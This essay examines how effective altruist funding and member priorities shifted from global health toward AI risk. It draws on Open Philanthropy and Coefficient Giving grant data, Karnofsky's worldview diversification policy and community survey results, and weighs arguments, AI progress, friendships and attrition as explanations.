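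For a few months in 2022, the FTX Future Fund shifted the balance of funding towards longtermism. It provided $97 million of the $139.5 million in longtermist grants that Maule had recorded for that year by late summer. The fund then collapsed, but funding fell by similar proportions in both areas between 2022 and 2024, by 9 per cent for global health and 13 per cent for longtermism, according to a comment on the 2025 update of *Historical EA funding data*.

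These records are easy to misread. One reader thought that FTX had given ten times as much to AI work as Open Philanthropy in early 2022, but had missed an AI grant of over $13 million that Open Philanthropy's database labelled "Longtermism". The 2025 update at first reported that AI was displacing global health funding, but its author withdrew the claim after readers pointed to missing grants. One reader estimated that the database was missing up to half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

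Open Philanthropy reported that it recommended more than $100 million of grants for the first time in 2016, not counting gifts to GiveWell's top charities. It also reported giving $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2021, up from $100 million the year before. According to a comment on *EA Funds*, a forum analysis of grants, it planned to give $500 million a year after that but did not, partly because FTX collapsed.

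The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, directed over $1 billion in 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. This raised technical AI safety's share of its giving from roughly 7 per cent to about 15 per cent. These figures exclude other AI work, such as governance.

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for that year from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) says this will nearly double what it had committed to them over the previous decade. According to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), the organisation is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. If the whole commitment counts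 towards that total, charities chosen by GiveWell will get about half.

Coefficient Giving calls the increase a one-off surge, so it may not last. It expects much more money in future, and says much of this depends on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets". The forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* takes this to mean shares in AI companies. If so, the AI boom is helping to fund bed nets, and the amount spent on each cause is even weaker evidence of which philosophy donors accept.

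### Dividing money between worldviews

In 2016 Open Philanthropy decided not to base all its giving on one argument. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) used "worldview" for a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Someone who accepts total utilitarianism and Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* may conclude that preventing catastrophes is far better than anything else. But someone who thinks a year of a chicken's life matters a tenth as much as a year of a person's can reach an equally strong conclusion about farm animals, because on Karnofsky's figures campaigns against cages would then do 1,000 times as much good per dollar as malaria nets. People who distrust both arguments will prefer to fund the nets.

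Open Philanthropy's policy was to put substantial resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible. Karnofsky's main reason was that returns diminish. He guessed that in a cause such as AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has $100 million and finds ten worldviews plausible. The first $10 million put behind the best worldview does 5 units of good, and the first $10 million put behind each of the others does 1 unit. Spreading the money evenly does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting it all behind the best worldview does 2 × 5 = 10.

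The case for spreading the money fails if one worldview is enough better than the others. In the example, the funder should concentrate once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. If it is 1,000 times as good, spreading the money does 1,009 units of good and concentrating it does 2,000. Karnofsky acknowledged that a difference of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns, and Bostrom's numbers imply a far bigger difference.

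He didn't accept that the difference was so large. He noted that some people would put the far future first even if the arguments for it were 99 per cent likely to be wrong, and he thought these people had left themselves no realistic way to change their minds. He tended to see the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable, applying the cluster thinking he had defended in 2014.

His other main argument was about fairness and didn't require comparing the worldviews. People with different values might agree, before any of them knew who would be rich, that whoever ended up with most of the money would also support the others' causes until returns there diminished. By her own standards, the rich person would achieve about half of what she could have, but the others would gain far more. He also thought it useful to keep staff in several fields in case Open Philanthropy changed its mind, and to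 make several different long-shot bets, because a funder that bet only on AI might never learn whether its judgement was good.

He didn't recommend the policy to someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, because such sums are too small for returns to diminish much. He gave no formula for the shares. Two years later, in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) proposed dividing the money into "buckets" according to how plausible each worldview was, how much was at stake if it was right, and what a fair agreement would require.

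The policy protected global health funding from the claim that the far future outweighs everything else. It also makes the grants hard to interpret, because a funder that came to think the far-future argument was probably right could still give most of its money to other causes. Even with the policy, Coefficient Giving had to make some budget decisions in 2026 in which giving more to one worldview meant giving less to another.

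### Did the arguments cause the change?

Global health easily came first in the 2015 survey, twelve years after Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* was published and two years after Beckstead finished his dissertation. Support for work on AI risk then rose steadily, which is consistent with an argument spreading slowly through books, essays and conversations. The later results fit that explanation less well.

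From 2018 to 2020, members raised their ratings of AI, nuclear security and other existential risks, as we would expect if more people had come to care about the far future. The pandemic probably contributed too. Pedersen and Moss also mention the war in Ukraine, but the full-scale invasion came two years after the 2020 peak. After 2020, support for nuclear security and other existential risks fell, while support for AI kept rising. Between 2022 and 2024, only AI and animal welfare gained support.

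Since 2022, the survey has also included a question on whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. The average response is neutral, but respondents are split between those who agree and those who disagree. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022 to a great deal of publicity, yet by 2024 agreement had fallen by about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. The collapse of FTX may have hidden some effect of the book. Even so, support for work on AI risk rose while agreement with longtermism didn't, so the recent rise must mostly have a cause other than longtermism.

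Visible progress in AI is the obvious candidate to explain why people and money moved towards AI risk. Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's sole chief executive, spent most of his time there on global health and policy and at first doubted that AI work was as important as his colleagues thought. In his letter, he writes that he half expected progress to slow down each year, but it didn't. He now sees continued fast progress as the default. His organisation more than tripled its spending on technical AI safety in 2025, partly because better models had made safety experiments more practical.

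But Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before the launch of ChatGPT. Berger told Smith that Open Philanthropy had been interested in "a low probability, but a really big outcome". That is expected-value reasoning, though it needn't count future generations. Progress in AI therefore explains the recent growth much better than it explains the early grants.

In 2024, people who put the long-term future first tended to give AI a higher priority, but they were hardly more likely to favour biosecurity or nuclear security. A longtermist could explain this by arguing that AI is much more likely than nuclear war to end humanity's future. People who favoured AI were also more willing to back long shots, more inclined to think that most future value lies in digital minds, and less willing to defer to mainstream experts. But people may also pick up this whole set of attitudes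 from their friends.

Many effective altruists probably picked up these arguments from the rationalist community, a loose network that formed around Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong and was worried about AI early on. In 2019, 12 per cent of the most engaged effective altruists' work was on rationality, twice the share for global poverty. Such ties made people more likely to hear about AI risk from someone they trusted. They could still have been persuaded by the arguments, since a person can hear an argument from a friend and accept it because it is good. Friendship is an alternative explanation only for people who would have rejected the same argument from a stranger, and those people can't be identified from the surveys.

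A few large donors determined where much of the money went. Open Philanthropy accounted for about $260 million of the estimated $416 million in funding in 2019, and most of the $7 billion it has given away so far came from Moskovitz and Tuna. If they had cared only about malaria, AI safety would have been a much smaller field. The donors' preferences explain members' opinions less well. In 2019, AI accounted for 18 per cent of the most engaged members' work but received only 10 per cent of the funding, and leaders wanted its share of resources to double. The donors were therefore more cautious about AI than the movement's core, although their grants created jobs that attracted more people to the field.

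### What people say about their own reasons

A group's average view can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 80 members favour global health and 20 favour AI. If 30 of the global health supporters leave and 30 newcomers who favour AI join, the group is evenly split.

Some recruitment of this kind seems to have happened. In a 2023 supplement to the survey, respondents said that effective altruism's general ideas had mattered more to them than its particular causes. But in *EA Survey*, 31.5 per cent thought they probably wouldn't have got involved if the movement had done little about the causes that interested them most. Some of these people will have come for poverty or animals, so the share who came for AI must be lower.

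Many existing members also changed their minds. In 2019, 42 per cent of respondents said they had changed cause since joining. Of these, 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty and 54 per cent had moved towards the long-term future. Each group made up nearly a quarter of all respondents, so recruitment alone cannot explain the shift.

These answers show that people's priorities changed, but not why. Someone who read Bostrom, made friends at a conference and then got a job in AI safety may sincerely credit Bostrom, because an argument is a more respectable reason than a friendship or a salary. She can't know what she would have believed if she had only read the paper. People also remember their old opinions badly and may exaggerate how much their views have changed.

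The surveys also miss people who have left. A member who prioritised poverty and quit because of the focus on AI doesn't appear in later editions, while one who changed her mind and stayed does. Rethink Priorities' *Engagement* calls this problem differential attrition. It also affects the gap in support for AI between highly engaged members and the rest. People may come to favour AI as they get more involved, or those who already favour it may stay longer because they find more jobs, friends and invitations. Rethink Charity warned in 2019 against reading too much into that gap.

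Researchers would have to survey the same people every few years, including those who leave the movement, to separate these explanations. Even that wouldn't explain the funding, because so few people made the decisions. Karnofsky, Tuna and Moskovitz read the arguments, knew many of the people who made them and watched AI improve in the same few years, so researchers can't isolate the effect of any one of these influences.
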